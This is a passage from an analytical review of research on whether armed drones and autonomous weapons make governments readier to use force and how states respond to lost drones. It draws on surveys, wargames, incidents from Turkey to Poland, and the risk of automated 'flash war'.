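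In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) argued that earlier experiments, including one by Walsh and Schulzke, may have exaggerated the effect of drones on support for using force. Leaders may choose drones when ground troops would be in unusual danger, so people who read about a drone strike may imagine a more dangerous place than people who read about troops. The two groups would then be judging different missions. McDonald and Walsh repeated the study in three new experiments, telling participants that the weather had determined whether drones or troops would attack. Support for the attack was then the same with either.

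This result weakens the case that drones make voters more willing to fight, but the weather story may have removed part of the effect it was supposed to isolate. If commanders would readily send troops on a clear day, a reader could conclude that troops would be fairly safe and that drones would remove little danger. The moral hazard argument concerns missions that would endanger troops, so the most useful experiment would state the expected number of deaths and vary it separately from the weapon.

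Public support also depends on concerns that replacing soldiers with machines does not change, such as legality. According to Shelby, Sarah Kreps found that arguments that drones might violate the laws of war strongly affected support for them. In a later experiment, Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found that legal arguments could affect support more than arguments about whether the strikes worked.

### Military officers

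The officers in Lin-Greenberg's study came from two American Air Force colleges. Of the 27 who could use a drone, 17 would have launched the attack, compared with 2 of the 25 who would have had to send ground forces. The sample is small, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance. A third of the officers in the drone group justified their choice by the lack of danger to American forces, a reason nobody in the other two groups gave.

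An officer who refuses to send troops may still be willing to use force. One Air Force major who turned down the bomber mission suggested waiting, or using a drone or a cruise missile instead. Each officer in the survey could judge only one plan, whereas a real headquarters could ask for another. The United States already had ways to attack without risking a pilot, and in 1998 it fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda targets in Sudan and Afghanistan. Drones therefore probably increase the number of attacks by less than the gap between 8% and 63% suggests, at least for a country with plenty of missiles. The increase could be larger for a country without them.

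Ten of the 27 officers with a drone still refused. Some doubted that it could destroy the factory, and others feared that a failed strike would provoke the chemical attack it was meant to prevent. Leaders sometimes risk soldiers instead when a machine is less likely to get the result they want. In May 2011, when American drones were regularly striking targets in Pakistan, President Obama sent commandos to kill Osama bin Laden, partly because an air strike might have left nobody sure that bin Laden was dead.

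Lin-Greenberg also ran a wargame in which seven teams of mostly military participants planned a reconnaissance flight near a hostile border. They could send a crewed aircraft or a drone with similar sensors. Six teams sent only the drone, and the seventh sent both. Two teams discussed the danger to rescuers if a crew went down. One participant joked, "who do you write a letter to if a drone is shot down?" Another did not want captured Americans paraded on television.

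The game shows how strongly officers prefer drones once they have decided to fly, but Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that it cannot show whether drones make them fly more often, because the teams had to choose one aircraft or the other. Staff officers also do not decide whether their country goes to war, but they choose which options reach the people who do. If they consider a mission without drones too dangerous, a president may never hear of it.

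### States that acquire armed drones

The increase in American drone strikes may suggest that drones make force easier to use. The United States carried out about 50 drone strikes between 2001 and 2008 and about 450 between 2009 and 2014, according to R&D World. The average rose from about six a year to 75. *Drone Proliferation in the Twenty-first Century* argues that drones make some states, especially democracies, more likely to attack suspected militants because no pilots are at risk.

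But in the second period the United States also had more drones, better intelligence and a new president who preferred strikes to large ground wars. Some of the strikes must have replaced raids or bombing by crewed aircraft, so not all of them were additional uses of force. In the campaign that reached Syria, drones carried out 875 of 3,800 air strikes between August 2014 and May 2015. Crewed aircraft carried out the rest, more than three quarters of the total, so American leaders were clearly willing to risk pilots over enemy territory.

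Iran offers a cleaner comparison. It rarely violated Pakistan's airspace before it built up its drone fleet, although it had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have flown reconnaissance missions. In 2017 it sent drones into Pakistan several times, and Pakistani fighters shot one down in June. Lin-Greenberg suggests that drones let Iran start operations it would not have risked with pilots. The timing is consistent with this, but a new worry about militants on the Pakistani side of the border could also explain the flights.

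Researchers could in principle answer such questions by comparing many countries, but selection distorts the comparison because states in territorial disputes and states that face terrorism are more likely to seek armed drones. If most states that plan a war buy drones first, drone owners will fight more than other states even if the drones don't change any decisions. Azerbaijan, for example, used Turkish and Israeli drones to great effect against Armenian forces in 2020, but it had wanted to recover the territory around Nagorno-Karabakh since losing it in the 1990s. The drones may have persuaded its leaders that they could win, or the leaders may have bought them because they had already decided to try.

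*The Small-State Drone Advantage* (Hung, 2024), a master's thesis at Duke University, tested whether small states with armed drones get into more or fewer crises. It covered pairs of states from 2000 to 2020 and controlled for wealth, military capability, type of government and alliances. Armed drones were associated with a 0.9 percentage point rise in the yearly chance of a crisis, but the rise was not statistically significant. The margin of error ran from a fall of about 3.6 points to a rise of about 5.4. Since a pair without drones had roughly a 4% chance of a crisis in any year, the result is compatible with drones preventing nearly all crises or more than doubling them.

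Hung's method of counting drones further weakens the result. Because purchase dates are hard to find, Hung counted a state as having drones only from the year it first attacked with them. A state that bought drones and stayed at peace because they deterred its neighbours would count as having none. The alliance data end in 2012, and half the observations drop out once the controls are added, so the full model probably misses most of the years in which small states acquired drones. Hung suggests that drones may draw some small states into conflict and keep others out, with the two effects cancelling out. This is possible, but the study could not have detected it.

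Researchers can reduce the selection problem by comparing each country with its own past, so that a country that has always been violent does not distort the result. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism or Are They Counterproductive?* did this for the 18 countries that had armed drones, using data from 2001 to 2019 and two-way fixed effects. If a country suffers 50 terrorist attacks a year before it gets drones and 30 afterwards, while attacks elsewhere fall from 20 to 15, this method attributes the extra fall of 15 to the drones. The study found that armed drone programmes were associated with significant reductions in terrorism.

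That finding fits poorly with the prediction by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that enemies who cannot reach soldiers will turn to terrorism, although their prediction concerns future armies of autonomous weapons. The method does not remove every kind of selection, because governments may buy drones when terrorism is at its worst, and terrorism might then have declined anyway. More importantly for the second link, the study measured how often drone owners suffered terrorism, not how often they used force. A country might suffer less terrorism because it often used drones to attack militants.

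A stronger test of whether drones cause disputes would use a change in supply unrelated to the buyers' quarrels. China's entry into the export market was roughly such a change, because from about 2011 it made armed drones much easier for non-democracies to obtain, while democracies gained less. If non-democracies began more disputes after 2011 than before, and democracies in similar regions did not, the buyers' existing plans would be unlikely to explain the increase.

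Newer data would help too. According to Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones*, 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. ("MALE" stands for medium-altitude, long-endurance.) That is more than the 18 countries in the terrorism study, and they bought too late for either study to count them as owners of Turkish drones, unless drones bought in 2020 were already in use. Most are regional powers or small states with neighbours they might fight, so studying them should teach us more about war between states than studying the American campaign against militants.

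### From drones to autonomous weapons

Applying these findings to autonomous weapons assumes that people will treat a machine that chooses its own targets like a drone with a distant pilot. The assumption is safe for some of the reasons that officers gave, because neither machine carries a crew who could be captured or need rescue. It is weaker for accuracy, the other attraction that Walsh and Schulzke identify, because people may trust a pilot's judgement more than they trust software.

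In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), 999 Americans read about either a remotely operated or an autonomous drone, with different risks that it would hit the wrong target. Their attitudes depended significantly on whether they thought the autonomous weapon made more mistakes than one with a human operator. Public distrust may therefore restrain governments only while the software is poor or people believe it is. Improving the software would remove that restraint, which supports the claim by Simmons-Edler and colleagues that better weapons make the political problem worse.

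People also seem to support autonomous weapons more when the weapons keep soldiers safe. Shelby describes a 2016 study by Michael Horowitz in which Americans were more willing to support their use when it could protect American troops. But *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) warns that earlier experiments surveyed almost only Americans and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated approval. People might object much more to a machine killing a neighbouring country's conscripts than to one killing terrorists.

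Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. They found that people accept military AI under certain conditions but are uneasy about lethal force with no human control. If that unease is strong enough, a government that sends an autonomous weapon could lose some of the support it gains by keeping soldiers at home. It would then benefit less politically than if it had sent remotely operated drones.

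However, surveys often measure people's views of either a weapon or a war, but not both. *AI on the Battlefield?* surveyed 2,500 Americans about developing lethal autonomous weapons. Support was associated with favourable views of AI, military power and American dominance, and with a belief that other countries were competing. Someone might want the weapons as a precaution against China but oppose using them in a war of choice, or want them banned but support a particular war that uses them.

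Support can also change after the first mistake. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) therefore varied a weapon's autonomy and separately measured support for using force, trust in the system, and blame for the drone's operator when an error killed civilians. Leaders considering war will care about blame as well as initial support. Autonomy would make using force politically safer for ministers if voters blamed the software or its operator, but riskier if they blamed the minister who had handed the decision to software.

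The size of the operation also matters. The experiments on drones mostly describe a single strike or raid, and most real strikes have hit militants who could not shoot back effectively. Walsh and Schulzke stress that drones reduce an attacker's losses most against an enemy who can neither destroy them nor easily do harm in other ways. An invasion of another state would meet air defences, last for months and probably kill many civilians. Approval of one strike on a chemical weapons factory does not show that voters would accept such a war, even if robots did all the fighting.

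Researchers have tried to check these claims against the behaviour of states that own drones. They cannot yet do the same for autonomous weapons, because outsiders can see a large drone on a runway but not a software update that lets it choose targets. The argument over Ukraine's Hornets shows that even after an attack, outsiders may not know what the weapon did without human input.

### The RAND dissertation on autonomous weapons

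The RAND dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* deals with autonomous weapons directly. In its game between major powers, a rival of the United States decides whether to use force against a third country, based partly on whether the rival believes American promises to help it.

The dissertation describes three incentives to attack: a better chance of success, smaller losses from war and a larger political benefit. A calculation with invented numbers, not taken from the dissertation, shows how they fit together. Suppose the third country is worth 100 to the rival, which has a 40% chance of taking it and expects to lose 45 by fighting. Attacking is worth 40 minus 45, or −5, so the rival does not attack. Raising the chance of success to 50%, reducing the expected losses to 35 or adding a political benefit of 10 would each change −5 to +5, and the rival would attack.

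The example also shows why the dissertation calls the incentives marginal. If the rival expected losses of 80 from the war, perhaps because it feared nuclear escalation, attacking would be worth −40. All three changes together would raise that only to −10. Here, autonomous weapons make attacking worthwhile only for a government that was already close to attacking.

By the same reasoning, the dissertation recommends that the United States adopt technology that improves its chances of success and makes it cheaper to mobilise, rather than technology that makes fighting cheaper. Mobilisation happens before the fighting, when a government decides whether to move its forces to a threatened ally. If moving them is cheap, a rival has more reason to believe they will come, and so less reason to attack. Robots stored near the ally might work well for this, although the rival could mistake them for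 preparations to attack.

In the dissertation, robots made no significant difference to Russian public support for an intervention. This result matters because most of the other evidence comes from Americans, while the moral hazard argument is supposed to hold for any government that answers to its public. Moral arguments influenced the Russians most. This fits Kreps and Wallace's work on legal arguments, since in both cases people responded to whether the action seemed justified.

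The null result from Russia may be wrong, because Russians may give a safe answer when asked about a war. If most people in every group did so, their answers would hide a real difference between the groups. The scenario may also have involved a cause that people already strongly supported or opposed, so using robots would have changed few minds. But if the result is right, a Russian government would gain little public support by sending robots. The political incentive would then be the weakest of the three in the game for Russia, unless sending robots won favor with others, such as generals or the families of men who would otherwise have to fight. The other two incentives, a better chance of winning and a cheaper war, would remain even if voters did not care who did the fighting.

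## How states respond when a machine is destroyed

In his thesis of remote-controlled restraint, Erik Lin-Greenberg argues that states retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crew. This is the best-tested reply to the fear that small conflicts will escalate. His main evidence comes from a set of wargames.

### The wargames

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes seven games with 28 American national security professionals, all with military experience. Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned them to teams of three to five. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draw up a response for a senior commander. Note-takers recorded the discussion and interviewed the team afterwards.

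Every team faced the same crisis. Dakastan, a fictional American ally, is in a border dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people aboard had died.

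| What the teams planned or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military recovery of wreckage or bodies | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate too far | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

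The teams that lost a drone responded without firing at anything. One moved later flights further from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the shootdown. Another planned to go to the United Nations, threaten sanctions and give later drones a fighter escort. A third made a diplomatic protest, raised its alert level and launched a new reconnaissance flight. The fourth sent aircraft on a show of force.

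The three teams that lost a crew all chose fairly small strikes. One would destroy a single missile site, using an aircraft that stayed over Dakastan. Another chose military hangars because it thought few people would die there. The third would attack anything that interfered with recovering the bodies.

Seven games are too few for ordinary statistics, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but the split is unlikely to be luck. Suppose three of the seven teams would have launched strikes whichever type of aircraft they lost. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, so the chance that exactly those three would be given the crewed aircraft at random is 1 in 35, or about 3%. The games are much weaker evidence of how large the difference would be in a real crisis.

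The games also could not separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of losing lives, because the people aboard the crewed aircraft died. Lin-Greenberg separated these effects in a survey of 158 American officers. Some read about a lost drone, and others about a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. They picked one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force or a limited strike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of the drone than to the loss of the crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so they were not reacting only to deaths.

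A Predator is also cheaper than an MC-12, at just over $4 million compared with $17 million. One player joked that Katunia was "helping us out" by getting rid of an old model. Teams that lost a crew never mentioned money, so price probably didn't drive their strikes, but it may partly explain why the other teams reacted calmly.

### Why the players held back

Lin-Greenberg looked for two motives: anger, which makes people want revenge and accept more risk to get it, and the practical wish to prevent the next attack. He found some anger among the teams that lost a crew. "The gloves are off," said an Army colonel. The teams that lost a drone joked about it, with one player asking where to bury the survivors.

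But every team spent most of its discussion on practical concerns. Players who had lost a drone worried more than Lin-Greenberg expected about what Katunia would do if they didn't respond. They still rejected a strike, and one team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They reasoned that a strike might kill Katunians, and that Katunia would then have to respond.

Their restraint therefore depended on judging force to be disproportionate, and that judgement could change after a second or third shootdown. The team that went to the United Nations also threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. The game ended there, so nobody knows whether the team would have carried out the threat.

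The same team's plan for fighter escorts has a drawback too, because it puts pilots within range of the missiles that hit the drone. After Iran reportedly tried to shoot down a Predator over the Gulf in 2012, the United States sent diplomatic notes and had F-22 fighters escort later drone flights, according to Military Times. Iran kept harassing drones but had not tried to shoot down a crewed aircraft by the time Lin-Greenberg spoke to the paper. This suggests that Iran draws the same distinction between drones and crewed aircraft. But if an Iranian missile had hit an F-22, the mild American response to an attack on a drone could have led to a pilot's death.

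All the players were American, so we can't tell from the games how Chinese or Russian officers would respond. Lin-Greenberg told Military Times about a retired senior Chinese officer who talked about drones and casualties much as Americans do. One conversation is weak evidence, and we can learn more from how Russia has actually behaved.

### Turkey in 2015 and Iran in 2019

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a drone that had entered its airspace near Syria. Russia, the apparent owner, publicly ignored the incident and did not visibly retaliate. In November Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and one of its two crew members died. This time Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

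This is about as close to an experiment as international politics gets, since both incidents involved the same two governments in the same area within six weeks. But the crew wasn't the only difference. Russia never had to admit that the drone was Russian, whereas it couldn't disown a jet with two airmen. Lin-Greenberg treats this as part of his explanation, because a government can more easily keep quiet about a loss when nobody is dead or in prison. The comparison therefore doesn't show how Russia would have responded to losing a drone that everyone knew was Russian.

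In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Navy drone that cost $130 million, and the incident was public. President Trump pointed out that "we had nobody in the drone" and said a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyber-attack instead of bombs. This restraint over such an expensive drone makes it less likely that the wargame teams held back only because a Predator is cheap.

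Trump wrote on Twitter that he had stopped strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, after learning that about 150 people might die. He judged those deaths disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. His reasoning is almost exactly what Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts, but another president might have let the strikes go ahead.

The loss of a crew doesn't usually start a war either. Russia never attacked Turkey itself for shooting down its jet. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States mobilised large forces, but President Nixon ordered no strike. The drone cases look safer than the crewed ones, but even the crewed ones were less likely to escalate than people tend to assume.

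### New rungs on the escalation ladder

Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues more broadly in *The Remote Revolution* that drones "add rungs" to the escalation ladder. He gives three reasons why drones cause less escalation than crewed aircraft: they gather intelligence that can prevent a dangerous confrontation, drone attacks offend the victim's honour less, and leaders respond less strongly when they lose a drone.

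In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* reports Lin-Greenberg's view that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone, because both governments could have kept silent. That is plausible, although Khrushchev might still have wanted to embarrass Eisenhower by displaying the wreckage.

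An extra option short of a bombing raid can replace the raid, but it also makes it easier for a government that would otherwise only have protested to start escalating. Lin-Greenberg accepts this, writing that his book "does not suggest that drones prevent war" and warning of moral hazard. The book's publicity is much less cautious, with its claim that his findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than people think.

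An earlier wargame produced both effects. In October 2015, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, brought together players from the military, academia and the media to play 12 scenarios against one another. According to its report, *Game of Drones*, states shot down intruding drones without hesitation and risked little backlash. But they also sent drones on missions that would have seemed too risky with pilots. One major power used them to enter a conflict for which it had little political will.

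CNAS ran no matching games without drones, so its evidence about the drones' effect is mostly the players' opinions. But its teams faced opponents who could respond, unlike Lin-Greenberg's. Some players found that sending a drone signalled hesitancy, and they preferred crewed aircraft when they wanted to look determined. A government in a serious confrontation may therefore put crews at risk on purpose, even if it has machines that could do the job.

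### When the machine has killed people

The aircraft in the wargames was unarmed and had hurt nobody, but an autonomous weapon may have killed people before an enemy destroys it. The government most likely to escalate would then be the one the weapon attacked, and the seven games did not test how that government would behave.

American experience in the Middle East suggests that a state responds with less force when an attack kills none of its soldiers. Between October 2023 and late January 2024, militias backed by Iran attacked American troops more than 150 times with drones and rockets. No American soldier died in those attacks, and the United States responded to only some of them, with limited strikes. On 28 January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The United States then hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

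The militias had used drones all along, so the deaths must have been what caused the stronger response. A drone's owner has less to avenge when it is shot down because no crew dies, but the drone can still kill people on the other side. Remote-controlled restraint should therefore be strongest when machines destroy other machines, and weakest when they do the job of infantry, which is to kill people or drive them out.

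### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The first drone battle between two nuclear powers, India and Pakistan, tested their restraint on a larger scale. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, and on 7 May India retaliated by striking nine sites in Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found evidence that Pakistan shot down up to four Indian jets that day, though Pakistan claimed six.

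Drone attacks began within a day. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* reports that Pakistani drones attacked military bases in 15 places that night and that Indian drones struck Pakistani radars on 8 May. Pakistan then launched missiles and drones at 36 places. These numbers may be unreliable because both governments spread false claims and Pakistan denied some of the attacks. On the night of 9 May, India fired cruise missiles at eleven Pakistani air bases, according to The Cipher Brief's *Here's why the next clash between India and Pakistan*. A ceasefire followed on 10 May.

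Some of this supports Lin-Greenberg. The BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* reported at the time that Pakistan claimed to have shot down 25 Indian drones within hours, and that India had said nothing in public. Neither government seems to have retaliated for the lost machines themselves. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025) adds that neither military reacted with extreme alarm to the nightly drone attacks.

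But the fighting still grew. ORF America's *2025 India Pakistan crisis* describes Pakistani drone swarms that "eventually escalated into a heavy air assault", to which India responded with larger strikes. The drones may have delayed those strikes by giving both sides a milder option for two days, or they may have kept the exchange going until one side lost patience. The sequence of events fits both explanations.

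India had already used cruise missiles on 7 May, before the drone exchange, but its targets changed during the conflict. It avoided Pakistani military sites on the first day and was hitting air bases by the last. In between, both sides used drones to probe or attack air defences. Brookings warns that a drone strike on an important radar could provoke disproportionate retaliation, because the victim may think a bigger attack is about to follow. This danger has little to do with whether anyone was aboard the aircraft or died in the strike.

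Cruise missiles have no crew either, yet Brookings places them near the top of the escalation ladder in South Asia, just below ballistic missiles, because they are fast and destructive and might be the prelude to a nuclear attack. Brookings places drones in a "murky middle ground". So drones seem less threatening partly because they are slow and carry small warheads. If designers make them faster and heavier, an opponent may come to treat them like missiles and care less that they have no pilot.

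After losing jets, India said that all its pilots were safe and neither confirmed nor denied the losses. It could therefore stay almost as quiet about the jets as Russia had about its drone in 2015. This fits the view that the fate of the crew matters more than the type of aircraft, though the officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey wanted a stronger response to a lost jet even when the pilot was safe.

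Other explanations for the ceasefire do not involve drones. The Stimson Center gives American diplomacy a major role in the final hours. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) draws on earlier crises, in which a shared fear of nuclear war helped each side trust that the other would not force it into a humiliating defeat.

### When nobody knows who gave the order

On the night of 9 September 2025, around 24 drones flew into Poland during a Russian attack on Ukraine. NATO forces shot some of them down, the first time they had used live fire against Russian weapons over alliance territory, according to Sydorenko (2025). Russia's defence ministry said the drones had strayed, but Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said somebody had guided them there.

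The number of drones that cross a border is evidence, but not proof, that the crossing was deliberate. Suppose Russia launches 400 drones at Ukraine and each has a 1% chance of straying into Poland, independently of the rest. On average four would cross the border, and the chance of 24 or more would be far below one in a million. But a single jammer might throw a whole group off course, so 24 strays could still be an accident. Liana Fix, a Europe specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued on a CFR podcast that jamming was not the full explanation. She said Belarus and Ukraine warned the Poles that drones were coming, while Moscow was silent at first. A more sceptical article in War on the Rocks pointed out that drones, missiles and debris had landed in Poland and Romania several dozen times since 2022. It said it was surprising that this hadn't happened more often, and concluded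 that President Putin had been careful to avoid a clash with NATO.

*Russian Drone Incursions in Poland and Romania* (Starinac and Bostenaru, 2025) reports that Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty. It did not invoke Article 5, the commitment to collective defence. *Poland's drone scare is not grounds for Nato escalation* (Kavanagh, 2025) notes that Polish officials also stopped short of calling the incursion an attack. Russia did not retaliate for the drones it lost. It had said they were there by mistake, so it would have struggled to present itself as the victim.

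Later that month, three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace. NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down, according to MIT News. The two incidents fit Lin-Greenberg's argument well, because NATO was more willing to fire at drones than at piloted jets, and firing at the drones did not lead to wider fighting.

Uncertainty about who had ordered the flight made it easier for Poland to stay calm, since a government can treat a possible accident as less than an attack. But the same uncertainty lets a hostile government test a neighbour's defences and deny doing so. CNAS observed that a drone's owner can always say it had lost contact with the drone. How people interpret an ambiguous act also depends heavily on what they want to happen next. Ukraine, which wanted more help from NATO, read the same facts as a sign that Russia was preparing for war with the alliance.

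In November 2026 a drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, briefly crossed into Poland, turned back and went on to Latvia. NATO jets tried twice to shoot it down and failed, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). It was unclear whose drone it was. Officials didn't know what type it was, and one said that a large Ukrainian attack on Russia that night might have thrown it off course. If the drone was Ukrainian, as it may well have been, retaliating against Russia would have punished the wrong country. On 27 November another drone briefly entered Latvia. Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reports that Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which came back without identifying the intruder's origin.

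Autonomous weapons would add to this uncertainty. A state that lost one would probably show the same restraint as it does over a lost drone, since neither has a crew. But when a remotely operated drone deliberately attacks something, the victim knows that a person chose the target. With an autonomous weapon, the owner can also blame the software, and the victim may be unable to check whether that is true. Lin-Greenberg leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous.

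### When incidents accumulate

Repeated attacks could weaken restraint, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, particularly if the losses make it hard for a military to do its job. A country that loses one drone a month would lose 4% of a fleet of 300 in a year, but all of a fleet of 12. A country with the smaller fleet would have much more reason to bomb the missile site shooting down its drones, even though no one dies in any of the attacks.

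Incursions also accumulate for the countries that face them. In September 2026 NATO jets shot down a suspected Russian drone over Lithuania, and in October Romanian F-16s destroyed two jet-powered attack drones over the Black Sea, according to the Bulgarian outlet Vesti, citing Newsweek. On 20 November three Russian weapons came down in eastern Poland during an attack on Ukraine. One was a Kh-101 cruise missile, and the others were probably a second missile and a jet-powered drone. The Vanguard USA's *NATO Council Meets on Russian Missiles That Hit Poland* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt. A Swedish pilot had permission to shoot down the suspected Kh-101 but didn't fire because bad weather kept him from identifying it.

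NATO again did not retaliate, but Poland asked its allies to start shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine that were heading for alliance territory. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the Polish defence ministry said NATO had rejected the idea. On 1 December, Secretary General Mark Rutte said allies still disagreed about shooting down drones and missiles over Ukraine, as B.T.'s *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (2026) reports.

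Such a policy would be a horizontal escalation, because NATO would be fighting in Ukrainian airspace. No single incursion had been serious enough to justify it, but after a year of them Poland was ready to propose it. Missiles did more than drones to prompt the request, so the case doesn't purely test how states respond to drones. But it shows why experiments with a single shootdown can miss how pressure builds over repeated incursions.

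### When a state counts on restraint

If governments learn that destroying a drone doesn't lead to war, they may send drones into rivals' airspace more often. Lin-Greenberg (2019) expected this in *Game of Drones* and pointed to China's regular flights near disputed islands in the East China Sea. Rivals may also become more willing to shoot drones down. In another of his wargames, players who expected little retaliation were more likely to do so.

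Critics also object that real cases may make drones look safer than they are, because governments may send them only on missions that matter little, where their loss causes little trouble. Lin-Greenberg replies that states also fly drones close to powerful rivals and over territory they care about. His games avoid the problem because he assigned the aircraft at random. The objection still applies to the incidents over Turkey, the Gulf and Poland, where governments chose which aircraft to send.

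If a government that wants the flights to stop treats each one as too small to punish, the flights will probably continue. One player who had lost a drone said that to "do nothing gives them a win". If the government instead responds more strongly than any single flight deserves, it risks the escalation it was trying to avoid.

NATO has mostly responded by shooting down what it can, which is expensive to do every week. Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem* (2025) calls it financially unsustainable to use advanced air-launched missiles against small drones. Arun Dawson, an air power researcher at King's College London quoted by Vesti, says each interception also uses up flying hours, maintenance and crew readiness that NATO may need against more serious threats. Cheaper interceptors would ease the problem, but the experts also propose action against the attackers' production and logistics, which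 in Russia's case would presumably mean hitting targets inside Russia.

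## How fighting between machines could escalate without a decision

A side that loses a drone holds back only if somebody decides to. When autonomous weapons fight each other, they may fire again before anyone can make that decision. The political scientist Michael Horowitz studied this danger in 2019. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on two features of autonomous weapons: they can operate faster than human-controlled ones, and people may have less control over what they do in battle.

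How fast a weapon reacts is separate from whether people can stop it. A warship's Phalanx gun reacts within seconds, but its crew can switch it off, while a sea mine may wait for months without the crew that laid it being able to call it off. Some routes to unintended escalation depend on speed, and others would exist even if the machines were slow.

### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described the danger of a "flash war", in which two sides' machines react to each other so quickly that people struggle to control the escalation. Warships have had automated missile defences since the 1980s, and he imagines automated fighting spreading over several decades until swarms of thousands of drones face each other along a whole front. Commanders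 could still give general guidance but could not intervene in real time.

Scharre takes the idea from "flash crashes" in financial markets, where trading programs respond to one another in milliseconds. The best known began at 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, when an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

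At 2:45 the exchange's software halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Share prices began to recover slightly later. The Dow Jones average briefly fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close, then regained about two thirds of that loss by the end of the day.

The fund's program and the programs that traded with it all did what their owners had programmed them to do, but their interaction caused harm. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, give a simpler example. In April 2011, an out-of-print biology textbook reached a price of $23.7 million on Amazon because two sellers' programs were reacting to each other. One program set its price just below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by almost 27%. At that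 rate, the price of a $100 book reaches $23.7 million in about 52 rounds.

A similar calculation, with invented numbers, shows how speed could leave people too little time to stop an escalation. Suppose that A's machines respond to every attack with 1.2 times the force used against them, and B's respond with 0.9 times. Each full exchange multiplies the violence by 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08, so after 60 exchanges it is about a hundred times greater. If an exchange takes a day, ministers have two months to change the settings. If it takes a second, they have a minute. But if B's machines respond with only 0.8 times the force, the multiplier is 0.96, and 60 exchanges reduce the violence to less than a tenth of its original level, however fast they happen.

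B could prevent the escalation without A's agreement by keeping its own response weak enough, but it would have to guess how weak because A's settings are secret. Altmann and Sauer argue that this secrecy means nobody could test such interactions beforehand. An air force can fly its swarm against a copy of that swarm or against its best guess at the enemy's software, but it first encounters the enemy's actual software in a crisis.

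In one scenario, two governments in a political crisis both fear war and have stationed swarms of autonomous weapons close together. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. A camera picks up sunlight glinting off metal, and the software classifies it as the flame of a rocket. One swarm fires, and the other fires back. An unexpected manoeuvre or a malfunction could start the same exchange of fire.

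Altmann and Sauer belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and want a ban, but they don't expect these mechanisms to operate when only one side has autonomous weapons. A flash war needs two well-equipped opponents, so it is unlikely when a strong state uses machines to attack a weak one, which is the case where moral hazard is most convincing.

### Where the comparison with markets fails

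Weapons are much slower than trades. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes 24 minutes to cover 60 kilometres, however quickly its software chooses a target. Weapons also run out, whereas a trading program can buy and resell the same contract thousands of times. A flash war between physical machines would therefore probably start only where the machines were already within range of each other, and it would end, perhaps within minutes, once they had destroyed each other or used up their ammunition. The generals would then have to decide how to respond to the losses, and could still stop the fighting.

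Cyber-attacks have no flight time and use no ammunition. Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI to be in cyberspace, since software already operates at machine speed there. A fast exchange between computer networks could also set off slower, conventional fighting. If an automated counter-attack strayed into a network that carried nuclear orders, the victim might mistake it for the start of a first strike.

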